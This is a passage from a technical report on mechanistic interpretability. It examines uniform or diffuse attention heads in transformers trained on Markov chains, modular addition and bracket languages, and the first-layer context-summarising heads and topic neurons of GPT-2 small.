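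ln(likelihood of chain n) = t × Σₛ fₛ ln πₙ(s)

The right-hand side depends only on the frequency vector and the length. Suppose a model has memorised two equally common chains. In the first, the long-run share of A is 0.6 and the probability of a B after an A is 0.6. In the second, these values are 0.3 and 0.7. The sequence A B A A B A B A has five As and three Bs, which makes the first chain about six times as likely as the second. The combined prediction for B is about 0.61, compared with 0.375 from frequencies alone. The head measures only frequencies, but the memorised tables make the prediction depend on the current token.

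Park and colleagues used two tests to tell the four algorithms apart. In the first, they shuffled the context, which preserves token frequencies but destroys information about pairs, and measured how much worse the model's predictions became. In the second, they checked whether its predictions for a new chain were closer to the training chains than to an equal number of random ones. They also found that a weighted mixture of the four algorithms fit the model's predictions almost perfectly.

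Frequency-based algorithms dominated early in training, and pair-based algorithms took over later. The number of chains mainly affected whether the model retrieved or inferred. With 64 chains, the model moved from unigram to bigram inference after about 600 steps. After about 1,000 steps, bigram retrieval slowly began to replace bigram inference. This shift improved predictions for the training chains and worsened them for new ones.

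The changeover also depended on how hard it was to gather pair information. When the researchers made each token encode the last transition as well as the current state, the model could count pairs without a matching step, and the unigram retrieval phase disappeared. Replacing rotary positional encodings with learned ones greatly delayed both pair-based algorithms. Unigram solutions seem to dominate early in training because they are easier to learn, even though they predict less well.

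Even a single trained model may use frequencies on some inputs and not on others. One model trained on 32 chains relied mostly on bigram retrieval in short contexts and on plain frequencies in longer ones. As a result, its errors on new chains first grew with context length and then shrank.

### The same flat pattern with different contents

To see what attention does in each phase, Park and colleagues trained a model with one head per layer on 64 chains:

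| Step | Main algorithm | First layer attends to | Second layer attends to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | all tokens, almost evenly | all tokens, almost evenly |
| 189 | Unigram inference | most tokens | all tokens, almost evenly |
| 855 | Bigram inference | the previous token | tokens that followed earlier copies of the current one |
| 110,133 | Bigram retrieval | the previous and current tokens | all tokens, almost evenly |

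The second layer has a flat attention pattern in three of the four rows, but it can't be doing the same thing each time. Before training, it averages vectors that the model has not yet learned to use. At step 189, both layers attend evenly, as a frequency count would require, but it's unclear how much of the counting each layer does. At the last step, the first layer seems to combine each token with the one before it, so a uniform mean in the second layer would contain the frequencies of pairs. Bigram retrieval needs these frequencies because a chain's likelihood depends on how often each pair occurs.

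In this report's terms, the second-layer head at the last training step is diffuse but not an averaging head, because the vectors it averages depend on more than the attended tokens. Its attention plot alone would not show this. Researchers who study a single checkpoint would also miss that the head had a sharper pattern partway through training.

This account of the last phase is plausible, but no intervention has confirmed it. Park and colleagues describe the attention maps as consistent with their algorithms, which they say causal experiments could help confirm. They also looked for the memorised chains in the last MLP by searching for neurons whose effect on the output resembled a row of a transition matrix. With four training chains, the best neurons matched the training rows much better than rows from new chains (an average KL divergence of 0.09 against 0.17). With 64 chains, the number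 used in the attention experiment, the averages were closer, at 0.11 and 0.13.

*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) describes a similar set of four phases, again divided by whether the model uses single-token or pair statistics and whether it memorises or generalises. It also identifies a threshold number of training chains above which the model uses the generalising pair-based solution at some point in training.

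### Longer patterns and real text

Training also plateaus when the next token depends on more than one earlier token. In a task where it depended on the last two, the models of Edelman and colleagues first guessed uniformly, then used the frequencies of single tokens, then pairs, then triples. *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers* (2025) tracked the two first-layer heads of a simplified model on such a task. Both heads attended uniformly at first, then to the previous token. The model then predicted from pairs for a long time before one head shifted to the token two places back. The paper explains the long plateaus by showing that the simpler solutions are near-stationary points, where the loss is almost flat and training therefore changes the model very slowly.

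The theory still covers mostly simplified models. For example, the guarantees in *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) apply to a special two-layer architecture and synthetic Markov data. For language models, *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* reports that a simple equation based on batch size and context size predicts when induction heads form, regardless of model size. How often and how reliably pairs of tokens repeat in the training text also strongly affects their formation.

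In the Pythia models that Adler, Byers and Crovella studied, fixed averages also became insufficient around the time induction appeared, but they still described part of what the heads did at the end of training. Averaging may therefore remain useful for longer when a model trains on natural text than when it trains on a Markov chain.

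## Uniform attention in modular addition and bounded bracket languages

The second-layer head in Park and colleagues' model had a flat attention pattern at several stages of training, but it seems to have averaged different things each time. Forcing attention to stay uniform throughout training is a more controlled way to test how much we can learn from a uniform pattern. Researchers have tried this with models that add numbers that wrap around like the hours on a clock, and with models that predict the next bracket in a nested string.

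### The midpoint of two numbers

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on modular addition, where sums wrap around as they do on a 12-hour clock (10 + 3 = 1). Their models added numbers from 0 to 58, wrapping around at 59. In one model, which had a single layer, they replaced all the attention weights with the same constant.

This model learned to space the numbers equally around several circles. On each circle, the number *a* has the angle *wa* and the coordinates (cos *wa*, sin *wa*), where *w* is a whole multiple of 1/59 of a full turn. The multiple differs between circles, so neighbours on one circle may be far apart on another.

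The head mixes the points for *a* and *b* in equal parts. (The constant was 1, so strictly speaking the head adds them, but the sum has the same direction as the mean and twice its length.) Two standard identities show where the mean lies:

cos x + cos y = 2 cos((x − y)/2) cos((x + y)/2)

sin x + sin y = 2 cos((x − y)/2) sin((x + y)/2)

Setting x = wa and y = wb and dividing by two gives

mean = cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

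The second part is the point at half the angle of the sum. The factor in front depends only on the difference between the two numbers, which is irrelevant to the answer. On a 12-hour clock, where each hour is 30°, four pairs that add up to 4 have these means:

| Pair | Mean | Length | Direction | Twice the direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | (0.50, 0.87) | 1 | 60° | 120° |
| 1 and 3 | (0.43, 0.75) | 0.87 | 60° | 120° |
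| 6 and 10 | (−0.25, −0.43) | 0.50 | 240° | 480°, the same as 120° |
| 5 and 11 | (0, 0) | 0 | none | none |

The hour 4 is at 120°, so doubling the direction gives the right answer for the first three pairs. Without doubling, the direction is ambiguous, because 4 and 16 are the same hour but half their angles are 60° and 240°. A negative factor also reverses the direction, and doubling corrects for that too. All midpoints for a given sum therefore lie on one line through the centre, and the points closest to that line form two opposite slices, which is why Zhong and colleagues call the method the pizza algorithm.

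The MLP can double the angle with absolute values, which it builds from neurons that set negative inputs to zero. Call the mean's coordinates *x* and *y*, its length *r* and its direction *t*. Because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t for every angle,

|x| − |y| ≈ r cos 2t

(|x + y| − |x − y|)/√2 ≈ r sin 2t

For 1 and 3, these formulas give (−0.32, 0.61), and for 6 and 10 they give (−0.18, 0.35). Both vectors point at about 117°, and the nearest hour is 4. The output layer then compares the result with every possible answer *c*, which gives the score

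score of c ≈ |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The MLP has removed the sign of the unwanted factor but not its size. The factor is the same for every *c*, so it doesn't change which answer scores highest, but it can make the margin very small. If the two numbers are exactly opposite, as 5 and 11 are on a 12-hour clock, the margin is zero. The hours 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 5 and 11 but a different sum, so no MLP could solve the problem from this circle alone. With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but the factor can still be as small as 0.027.

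Other circles help because a pair that is nearly opposite on one is usually not opposite on the others. Zhong and colleagues tested this by removing all but one circle from the embeddings. Accuracy fell to 32.8% overall and to zero for particular values of a − b, as the factor predicts. The pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the output scores that remained.

### From constant to ordinary attention

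Nanda and colleagues had earlier described a different solution in a transformer with ordinary attention. In their clock algorithm, the model adds the two angles directly:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

This requires multiplying a coordinate of *a* by a coordinate of *b*. Ordinary attention can do that because it multiplies the values by weights that depend on the tokens, but constant attention can't because its weights are fixed.

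To find out when models learn each algorithm, Zhong and colleagues varied what they call the attention rate, α:

new weight = α × ordinary weight + (1 − α) × 1

They used two measures to classify the trained models. Gradient symmetricity compares how an output score responds to small changes in the embedding of *a* and in the embedding of *b*. If the model uses only the sum of the embeddings, both changes have the same effect and the measure is 1. Distance irrelevance is the variation in the correct answer's score among pairs with the same difference a − b, divided by its overall variation. A low value means that the difference largely determines the score, as in the pizza formula.

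| Model | Gradient symmetricity | Distance irrelevance |
|---|---|---|
| Constant attention | 0.99 | 0.17 |
| Ordinary attention | 0.33 | 0.85 |

As the attention rate increased, one-layer models switched quite sharply from pizza-like to clock-like values. Wider models switched at a higher attention rate. Zhong and colleagues suggest that extra width benefits the linear layers more than attention, since each attention weight remains a single number.

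Neither algorithm was found exclusively with one kind of attention. After several attempts, the researchers found a very wide model (1,024 dimensions) that used ordinary attention but had a gradient symmetricity of 0.995 and a distance irrelevance of 0.156, which classified it as a Pizza model. Both measures apply mainly to models with circular embeddings, and only 34% of the successful one-layer models had such embeddings. The rest arranged the numbers in other ways, such as along a line, and some of these models had low attention rates.

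### An MLP that computes areas

Zhong and colleagues' formula for doubling an angle uses only a few directions, but the MLPs in trained models have hundreds of neurons. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) explain what those neurons do together. Their transformer gives *a* and *b* a constant weight of 1/2 each, so the head computes an ordinary mean.

Each neuron measures the mean along its own direction φ and outputs zero if the result is negative. Its effect on the score of answer *c* is proportional to cos(wc − 2φ), so the neuron's output angle is twice its input angle. In the model they studied most closely, this relationship was almost exact, and the neurons' directions were spread fairly evenly around the circle. Adding up the neurons' contributions is then like estimating the area under a curve with narrow rectangles, one for each neuron. The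 exact area is

∫ max(0, cos(t − φ)) cos(wc − 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(wc − 2t)

with the integral taken over a full turn. Since 2t is the angle of a + b, this is the desired score, ⅔ cos(w(a + b − c)), before multiplication by the length of the mean. Zhong and colleagues' two formulas are a crude version of the same sum, with eight evenly spaced directions.

In the main model, the sum differed from the exact area by only 3% to 5%. Yip and colleagues also derived guaranteed limits on the error from the weights alone. These limits were much looser, at 48% to 70%, but any limit below 100% shows that the explanation captures something about the weights. They repeated the analysis on 151 models with different random seeds. In 100 of these, every neuron had the same main frequency in its input and its output, and the errors were below 10% for 82% of the circles in those models. The explanation therefore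 fits many constant-attention models well, but constant attention doesn't guarantee that it will fit.

Yip and colleagues also found a discrepancy. The complete output scores of their main model fitted the clock formula better than the pizza formula (R² of 0.98 against 0.86), although constant attention can't multiply the two inputs. The cause is that most neurons respond weakly to a second frequency, twice their main one. This adds a term proportional to

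−cos(w(a − b)) × cos(w(a + b − c))

For nearly opposite numbers, cos(w(a − b)) is close to −1, so the new term favours the correct answer where the pizza algorithm is weakest. If the term had a weight of 0.4, for example, the combined factor would be 0.6 for equal numbers, 0.71 for numbers a quarter turn apart and 0.4 for opposite numbers, instead of 1, 0.71 and 0. Because the unwanted factor varies less, the scores resemble those of the clock algorithm, and anyone who tried to identify the algorithm from the output scores alone would choose the wrong one.

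### Are the clock and the pizza different algorithms?

This makes it less certain that distance irrelevance separates two algorithms, since a pizza model that compensates well could also have a high value. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and argue that constant and ordinary attention lead to the same algorithm.

They group neurons with the same frequency and examine their inputs. In their account, each neuron receives cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ′). If φ and φ′ are equal for each neuron, the group's inputs depend only on the sum of the two points on the circle, and plotting them for all pairs (a, b) produces a filled disc. If φ and φ′ are independent, the plot is a torus, the surface of a ring, which needs four dimensions. Under these assumptions, the plot cannot be the empty circle that a clock would produce.

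Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues then examined the pizza and clock models that Zhong and colleagues had published. Both produced a disc, with more than 99% of the variance in two dimensions. In both models, activity was strongest for pairs of similar numbers, a pattern previously thought to be typical of the pizza model. A network that received the two embeddings side by side, rather than summed, produced a torus.

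*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) also finds a common algorithm in the same two models. A neuron with a frequency of 15, for instance, responds similarly to numbers about four apart (59/15 ≈ 3.9). Each frequency narrows the possible answers, and together they leave only one. The paper compares this to the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders after division by several other numbers.

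The disc is good evidence that the clock model's MLP also starts from something close to a midpoint. But the two models behave differently when researchers leave them with a single circle, since the clock model's accuracy doesn't depend on a − b. Whether they use the same algorithm depends partly on how detailed the description of the algorithm is. If Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues are right, models with constant attention weights and models with learned ones can carry out the same computation, so different attention doesn't prove that the algorithms differ.

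### Brackets of several types

The bracket classifier that Redwood Research studied labeled strings with one type of bracket as balanced or unbalanced. With several types, a model also has to keep track of which bracket to close next, because ([]) is balanced but ([)] is not. The balanced strings with *k* types of brackets form a Dyck language. Its bounded version limits the depth, which is the number of brackets open at a given point, to at most *D*.

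A program would normally solve this with a stack, a list from which it always removes the newest item. The obvious attention pattern for a transformer is to look at the last unmatched open bracket. Earlier studies had found such stack-like patterns in trained models and shown how to construct them. In *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) asked whether a model needs this pattern to predict the next bracket. They use "myopic" to describe methods that examine one component at a time.

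Their main theorem concerns transformers with two layers. It assumes that the first layer's output at each position depends only on the bracket's type and depth. It also assumes that layer normalisation rescales the second layer's attention output to a fixed length before the model adds it to the residual stream. Consider an open bracket and its partner, and let s(q, ·) be the attention score that a later closing bracket *q* gives to each. The theorem's balance condition is

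s(q, open) − s(q, partner) = s(q′, open) − s(q′, partner)

for all closing brackets *q* and *q′* that leave at least one bracket open. In other words, the difference in score within a matched pair mustn't depend on which bracket is attending.

A model must satisfy this condition if it predicts optimally for strings of every length and no bracket's value vector vanishes in the normalisation. Inserting the same matched pair into a string repeatedly doesn't change the correct prediction. But if the pair's weighted values didn't sum to zero, they would eventually outweigh the information about the brackets that are still open. The two weighted values must therefore cancel for every attending bracket, which is possible only if the difference between their scores is the same for each one.

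The condition is also sufficient when the first layer's output vectors are linearly independent. In that case, for any scores that satisfy the condition, there are value vectors and a six-layer MLP that make the predictions optimal. Uniform attention satisfies the condition because all its score differences are zero.

In Wen and colleagues' construction, both layers can use uniform attention. For example, the unfinished string `([]()` has three open brackets and two closing brackets, and a start token is placed in front of it. The first layer gives open brackets a value of +1 and closing brackets −1, and it records the start token in a separate coordinate. Averaging over all six tokens gives (3 − 2)/6 for the brackets and 1/6 for the start token, and the ratio of these averages is the depth, 1. As in RASP, the start token provides a reference for converting an average into a count.

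In the second layer, each type of open bracket has a separate value vector for each depth, and the matching close bracket has the opposite vector. The square brackets cancel, and so do the inner round brackets. This leaves one sixth of the vector for a round bracket at depth 1, which is the bracket to close next. Normalisation removes the factor of one sixth. An even average therefore contains the same information as the stack, but the attention pattern doesn't reveal it. Models that Wen and colleagues trained with uniform attention reached more than 99% accuracy.

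The result depends somewhat on the architecture. Standard GPT models normalise after adding the attention output to the residual stream, and a similar balance condition would make that output shrink towards zero in very long strings. The construction would then fail at some lengths, though Wen and colleagues found that attention patterns in standard models were just as hard to interpret.

### Equal accuracy, different patterns

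The theorem shows what is possible, but training might still favour the stack-like pattern. Wen and colleagues trained two-layer models with one head per layer on strings of fewer than 28 brackets, with two bracket types and a maximum nesting depth of 4. All the models predicted at least 97% of closing brackets correctly, but most did not have stack-like attention.

To measure how much the patterns varied, the researchers took two models, squared the difference between each pair of corresponding attention weights and added up the results. For a string of 16 brackets, models that differed only in their random starting weights had an average score of 2.20 with positional encodings and 2.27 without. Randomly generated patterns scored 2.85. In a further experiment with a slightly different architecture, they compared the layers separately on strings of 19 brackets with a maximum depth of 4:

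| Bracket types | Layers in the model | Variation in layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0.05 | 7.7 | – |
| 2 | 3 | 0.07 | 5.1 | 24.1 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.18 | 9.3 | – |
| 3 | 3 | 0.23 | 8.4 | 25.7 |

The random baseline was 3.33. Trained patterns can differ by more than that because random weights are fairly spread out, whereas two sharp patterns focused on different tokens can differ by up to 2 at every position. But the first layers hardly varied, and in the three-layer models their attention was close to uniform. Uniform attention would suit a layer that computes depth, but the experiment didn't test what those layers compute.

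Two findings limit what can be concluded about attention from these figures. When Wen and colleagues fixed the first layer's output to contain only type and depth, the variation fell from over 2 to 0.24, so much of the diversity in the second layer seems to come from differences in its input. The models were also equally accurate only on short strings. Their accuracy was far from perfect on strings of 400 to 500 brackets, so some of them, like the histogram models, may have learned different algorithms that give the same answers on short inputs.

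### What a uniform pattern settles

A head with uniform attention can't select one token over another or multiply two embeddings, so any explanation that needs either operation must place it elsewhere in the network.

Uniform attention doesn't determine what the head averages or what the MLP does with the result. In the bracket construction, two layers have the same attention pattern, but one computes the depth and the other the list of open brackets. In modular addition, a model with constant attention could place the numbers along a line instead of a circle. The mean would then be (a + b)/2, and the MLP would have to double it and subtract 59 if the sum were 59 or more. Attention plots would look the same for this model and one that uses the pizza algorithm. Zhong and colleagues found line-like embeddings in some models but left open how those models compute the answer.

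Defenders of attention-based explanation can reply that an explanation of one trained model isn't invalid just because other solutions exist. Wen and colleagues accept this, and say their results don't contradict work that traces a complete circuit. They also cite Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), who found flaws in some of the earlier arguments against attention as explanation. One lesson they draw from that debate is that researchers have to define what they mean by an explanation.

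The balance condition supports a moderate version of the defence. It describes attention scores, and it becomes informative when combined with the values. Wen and colleagues measured how far matched pairs were from cancelling and found that models further from cancellation generally did worse on long strings. Adding a training penalty that encouraged cancellation improved accuracy on long strings. When they used unfinished strings instead of complete ones, the correlation disappeared, but the penalty still helped.

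Defenders can also point out that heads with clear patterns may matter more than those without, although the evidence depends on how researchers measure importance. Wen and colleagues contrast two 2019 studies. Kovaleva and colleagues disabled heads one at a time and found that the most important head in each layer usually had no interpretable pattern. Voita and colleagues removed heads gradually while the rest of the network adapted, and most of the surviving heads had a recognisable function. A diffuse head could therefore be essential to a trained model but replaceable after further training.

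## First-layer heads in GPT-2 small that summarise recent tokens

Most of the averaging heads explained so far come from small transformers trained on artificial tasks. GPT-2 small, OpenAI's 2019 language model trained on web text, seems to have similar heads. In *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, Alex Gibson (2025) argues that six of the twelve heads in the model's first layer jointly summarise the recent text, and that neurons in the first MLP use this summary to recognise the kind of text. The analysis first appeared as a forum post without peer review. The later paper adds measurements and contradicts the post on a few details.

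Such a claim is easiest to test in the first layer, because the values there don't yet contain any surrounding context. The only thing left to show is that the heads' attention weights follow a simple fixed rule.

### A positional factor and a content factor

GPT-2 adds a learned position vector to the embedding of each token. For a given current token, a head's score for an earlier token is therefore roughly the sum of a part that depends on position and a part that depends on the token. The softmax exponentiates the scores, which turns this sum into a product:

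weight on position *i* = posᵢ × f(xᵢ) / D

D = pos₁ × f(x₁) + … + posₙ × f(xₙ)

Here xᵢ is the token at position *i*, f(xᵢ) is its content factor, and *D* is the softmax denominator. The positional factors posᵢ, which Gibson calls the positional kernel, add up to 1. They are the attention pattern the head would have if every token in the text were identical.

Suppose three tokens have positional factors of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, and the head favours the first token by a factor of two. The products are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.5, and their sum, *D*, is 1.2. Dividing each product by *D* gives weights of 0.33, 0.25 and 0.42.

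In most first-layer heads, the positional part of the attention score falls roughly linearly with distance. The softmax exponentiates the score, so this part makes the attention weight decay exponentially. For example, if the score drops by 0.02 per token, the weight drops by about 2% per token and is down to 37% of its initial value after 50 tokens. A steeper slope makes the head attend only to the nearest tokens.

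The split isn't exact because GPT-2 applies layer normalisation before attention, and the amount of rescaling depends on the token and the position together. Gibson approximated this step and compared the resulting attention with the real attention on 100 web texts. The approximation typically moved about 5% of the attention to the wrong positions.

The forum post sorts the twelve heads by these two factors:

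| Heads | Positional kernel | Content factor | Proposed role |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 4, 7 | mainly the previous five tokens | varies a lot | join pieces of words |
| 0, 2, 6, 8, 9, 10 | decays over about 50 tokens | varies less | summarise the context |
| 1 | decays slowly | strongly favours copies of the current token | find nearby duplicates |
| 5 | nearly even over the whole text | strongly favours copies of the current token | find duplicates anywhere |
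| 11 | nearly even over the whole text | not described | unexplained |

Head 5 shows why both factors are necessary. It has the flattest kind of kernel, but nearly all its attention goes to copies of the current token, so its attention is diffuse only when there are many copies.

The groups are less distinct than they appear in the table. A follow-up post, *Duplicate token neurons in the first layer of GPT-2*, counts three duplicate-token heads in this layer instead of two. The third is presumably head 10, which the original post described as favouring duplicates but otherwise attending fairly evenly.

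### Why the denominator is nearly constant

The denominator, *D*, includes a term for every token in the text so far, so one token's contribution generally depends on all the others. The central step in Gibson's argument is that *D* hardly changes for the six contextual heads.

Treat the earlier tokens as independent draws from one distribution, and let σ² be the variance of their content factors. The variances of independent terms add up, so (ignoring the current token, which is fixed)

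variance of D = σ² × (pos₁² + pos₂² + …)

If the kernel gives equal weight to *m* tokens, each squared factor is 1/m², and together they sum to 1/m. *D* then has variance σ²/m and standard deviation σ/√m. For an uneven kernel, *m* is the effective number of tokens, calculated from the kernel rather than the attention weights.

A kernel that falls to 37% of its value every 50 tokens has an effective number of about 100. If the content factors have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the standard deviation of *D* is only 0.05, compared with 0.22 for a head spread over five tokens. The heads that join word pieces also have more variable content factors. Treating *D* as a constant is therefore reasonable for the contextual heads but not for heads 3, 4 and 7.

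Chebyshev's inequality, which uses only the variance, guarantees that *D* differs from its mean by 0.2 or more at most 6% of the time in this example. If every content factor also lies between 0.5 and 1.5, Hoeffding's inequality lowers this bound to about 0.07%.

But tokens in real text are not independent. A Java program contains unusual tokens throughout, so averaging over more of it doesn't bring *D* closer to the value for ordinary prose. The argument implies that *D* is stable within a text, but not that it is the same across texts.

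Gibson's measurements are consistent with this. With "the" as the current token, *D* stayed moderately stable throughout each text, but in head 2 its value was clearly different for a Java text. Across 1,000 web texts, *D* clustered around a common value, with the most variation in heads 0, 6 and 8. The forum post points out that the model needn't have learned anything special for this to happen, since even random content factors would average out to about the same value in most texts.

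### A decaying bag of tokens

Once *D* is replaced by a constant *c*, each token adds a fixed vector to the head's output, scaled only by the positional factor. The six contextual heads have similar kernels, so we can also add up their outputs:

combined output ≈ pos₁ × u(x₁) + … + posₙ × u(xₙ)

u(t) = the sum of f(t) × v(t) / c over the six heads

Here v(t) is the head's value vector for token type *t*, and *f*, *v* and *c* differ between heads. The combined output is a bag of tokens in which recent tokens count more. Order hardly matters over short distances, because swapping two neighbouring tokens changes their positional factors by only about 2%.

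Even with the exact denominator, each head's output would depend only on which tokens occur and how far back they are. Replacing the denominator with a constant makes the contributions additive. We can calculate *u* for every token in the vocabulary without running the model on text that contains it.

The small transformers trained on Markov chains also learned token frequencies before anything else, but they had only a few token types. GPT-2 small has far more token types than dimensions, so the summary can't contain a separate count for each type. A neuron can respond differently to two contexts only if the vectors for their typical tokens point in different directions.

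The bag of tokens also limits what first-layer neurons can represent. According to the forum post, apart from head 11, only the contextual heads provide information about tokens more than about seven positions back. The duplicate heads can attend further back, but mainly to copies of the current token. A first-layer neuron that responds to sentiment, language or writing style must therefore do so through the mix of tokens. Subjects with overlapping vocabularies, such as mathematics and topology, should have similar summaries.

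### A neuron that recognises British English

Each MLP neuron computes a weighted sum of its input. Applying its weights to u(t) gives each token type a score, which is positive if the token pushes the neuron towards firing and negative if it pushes the other way. The neuron's input from the six heads is the average of these scores, weighted by the positional kernel.

To find neurons that depend on context, Gibson kept each neuron whose twentieth-largest token score exceeded 5. Using the twentieth score prevents one or two odd tokens from qualifying a neuron. About 100 of the 3,072 neurons in the first MLP pass this threshold, and most have token lists that fit a recognisable topic, such as astronomy, religion, American football or computer code.

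This search relies almost entirely on the weights, but *Positional kernels of attention heads* acknowledges that the weights alone don't provide the constants *c*. The paper gets them by running the model once on an ordinary text, called the calibration text. This text supplies only six numbers, one denominator for each head, so it can hardly determine which topics the search finds. For example, neuron 704 did not activate on the calibration text, but its token scores still identify it as a neuron for British and other Commonwealth English.

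Its highest-scoring tokens include "London", "BBC", "favour", "centre" and "labour". Its lowest-scoring ones include "favor", "center", "Texas", "baseball" and "gotten". Some high-scoring tokens are word fragments, such as "recogn", "organis" and "emphas". The American spellings "recognize" and "recognized" are whole tokens in the low-scoring list. The British spelling is rarer in web text, so GPT-2 presumably splits "recognise" into "recogn" and an ending, which makes the fragment a sign of British spelling.

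The following example uses words from these lists, but the scores are illustrative. The positional factors come from a kernel that falls to 37% every 50 tokens, with all other tokens scoring zero:

| Token | Distance back | Positional factor | Score | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| colour | 5 | 0.018 | +6 | +0.11 |
| gotten | 10 | 0.016 | −5 | −0.08 |
| London | 20 | 0.013 | +5 | +0.07 |
| favourite | 40 | 0.009 | +6 | +0.05 |
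| Total | | | | +0.15 |

The three British words slightly outweigh the American one. Even a strong clue contributes only about a tenth of a point, so the neuron gets a large input from these heads only when there are many clues or frequent ones.

Gibson compares this to Naive Bayes, a simple text classification method that scores each word by how much more common it is in one class than in the other, then adds up the scores as if the words were independent. The heads average the scores instead, which would normally discard information about the amount of evidence. But after the first hundred tokens or so, the kernel's effective window stays about the same size, so the average is the sum over that window divided by a constant.

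The token scores can also be more informative than the texts that activate a neuron most. For neuron 704, those texts are mainly price lists full of pound signs, because "£" is strong evidence of British text. Some automated methods that use only such examples have labelled neuron 704 a finance or currency neuron. That label is implausible because the token scores for "favour" and "favor" contrast.

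Another neuron, 1121, has scores of about +1 for tokens containing an open bracket and −1 for those containing a close bracket. It therefore receives roughly the difference between the shares of open and close brackets, as in Redwood Research's bracket classifier. But because the kernel decays, a bracket opened a hundred tokens ago has much less influence than one just closed, so the neuron can only detect a recent imbalance and can't check whether a long text is balanced.

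The published list of neurons probably makes the method look tidier than it is. Gibson asked DeepSeek R1, a language model, to label neurons from their top tokens, and told it that the scores were performing Naive Bayes classification. Gibson also told it to leave out neurons dominated by odd tokens and to omit offensive ones. The list can therefore show that many neurons have a recognisable topic, but not what fraction of all context-dependent neurons do.

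We know what makes these two neurons fire, but not what the rest of the network does with them or how they affect GPT-2's spelling of the next word. Neuron 300 has almost the same token scores as neuron 704, but the forum post reports that the two have opposite effects on the residual stream. It suggests that they may partly cancel to keep the total from becoming too large.

### How close the predictions are

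The forum post illustrates the fit with neuron 1710, which responds to religious text. The prediction followed the overall rise and fall of the neuron's activation and tended to match the model on when the neuron fired, but individual values were off by about 0.5. That error is large compared with the effect of a single token. For example, if the newest token has a positional factor of 0.02 and a score of 5, it contributes 0.1, which is a fifth of the error.

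The later paper measures the fit more systematically. Gibson replaced the current token with "the", ran the model, and calculated how much the six heads contributed to each neuron's input. Over 1,000 web texts, the median correlation between the real and predicted contributions across the neurons was 0.95, and the median fraction of variance unexplained was 0.14.

A correlation of 0.95 would leave only about 0.10 of the variance unexplained if the predictions had the right scale and offset. The additional error suggests that they are also slightly off in one of those respects, which fits the small systematic bias that Gibson noticed for some neurons but couldn't explain. (The two medians may belong to different neurons, so this is only a rough comparison.)

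These figures are not directly comparable with the error of 0.5. The paper tests only the six contextual heads, with "the" as the current token, while the forum post predicted the neuron's whole input, including rough approximations for the other six heads. The paper's test isolates the averaging claim better, but it excludes one of the most likely sources of error.

A wrong denominator would also produce a good trend but poor individual values. If the real *D* in some text is 25% smaller than the constant, the head's contribution is a third larger than predicted at every position, but tokens that push the neuron up still push it up. If all six heads had the same error, the prediction would have the right sign but the wrong size. If their errors differed, the balance between tokens would also change, which could move a neuron across its threshold.

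The approximation systematically underestimates how strongly the heads activate neuron 1710 on the Bible, which has an unusual proportion of stop words (very common words such as "the" and "of"). Its prediction was more accurate for the astronomy neuron, where both test texts had typical proportions of stop words.

Neither version includes an experiment that disables the six heads or swaps their outputs between texts. This matters less in the first layer than it would in later layers, because the formula comes from the weights and the main approximations can be checked one at a time. But such an experiment would be needed to find out whether the summary affects GPT-2's predictions.

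### Which assumptions are weakest

Using "the" as the current token is probably the most important simplification, and the forum post describes it as the main source of error if its other approximations hold. For most other current tokens, *D* also seems stable across texts, but the content factors change, so each current token has a somewhat different bag of tokens. According to the post, this variation is greatest in heads 0 and 2.

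A separate hand analysis of the same layer suggests that this variation has a purpose. The fragment "Aber" occurs mainly in "Abercrombie", a clothing company, and "Aberforth", a character in the Harry Potter novels. When "Aber" is the current token, head 2 attends more to earlier words that would help to tell the two apart. Head 0 behaves similarly for vocabulary such as sport and coding, and head 8 for vocabulary such as cars and drugs. In these cases the current token determines which earlier words get extra weight, so the head does more than summarise the text. This selectivity would hardly be visible with a neutral word like "the".

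The same analysis classifies some other heads differently. It groups head 6 with the heads that join word pieces, mainly for foreign names and program code, and suggests that head 9 attends to words loosely related to the current one. Both accounts can be partly right, because the hand analysis concentrated on the tokens for which a head's scores vary most, whereas the contextual account describes how the head behaves for an ordinary current token.

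Heads that attend much more to certain words cause a different problem, because their denominators depend on how many of those words a text contains. The forum post says that head 6 attends more to keywords and head 8 to stop words, while Gibson's later paper says that heads 0, 6 and 8 all emphasise stop words to varying degrees. Both say that heads 6 and 8 have unstable denominators, and for ordinary prose the error from using a constant is at most about 25% in the worst heads. For unusual texts, Gibson recommends calibrating on text of the same kind, such as program code when studying neurons that respond to code.

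Layer normalisation matters less, at least in the middle of the context window. The length of the combined token and position vector varies by up to about 20% depending on the token, which distorts the positional part of the score. Near position 500 that part is close to zero, so the distortion is small. The positional part is larger near position 1,000, where the approximation should be less reliable. The neuron search used position 512, which is close to the best case.

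The beginning of a text is another exception. The marker at the start of each text has a large content factor and takes up much of the attention for roughly the first 50 to 100 tokens, like an attention sink. This weakens the evidence for any topic, so later layers may have to detect the same context at different strengths.

### Other heads, layers and models

Other researchers examined all 144 heads in GPT-2 small with sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's activations into simpler features. For each head in the first layer, they looked at the ten features most associated with it. Nine of head 5's ten features involved duplicate tokens, as expected from the forum post. Six of head 8's ten tracked the context, including one for text about cars, which also fits the hand analysis. Head 9 had features for long-range context such as headlines and nutrition labels.

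These researchers also estimated that at least 90% of the model's heads have several unrelated roles, as some heads do in the much larger Claude 3.5 Haiku. "Contextual head" may therefore describe only one of the things each of the six heads does. The bag-of-tokens account could still hold for a neutral current token, but the six heads would be less alike than a single shared formula suggests.

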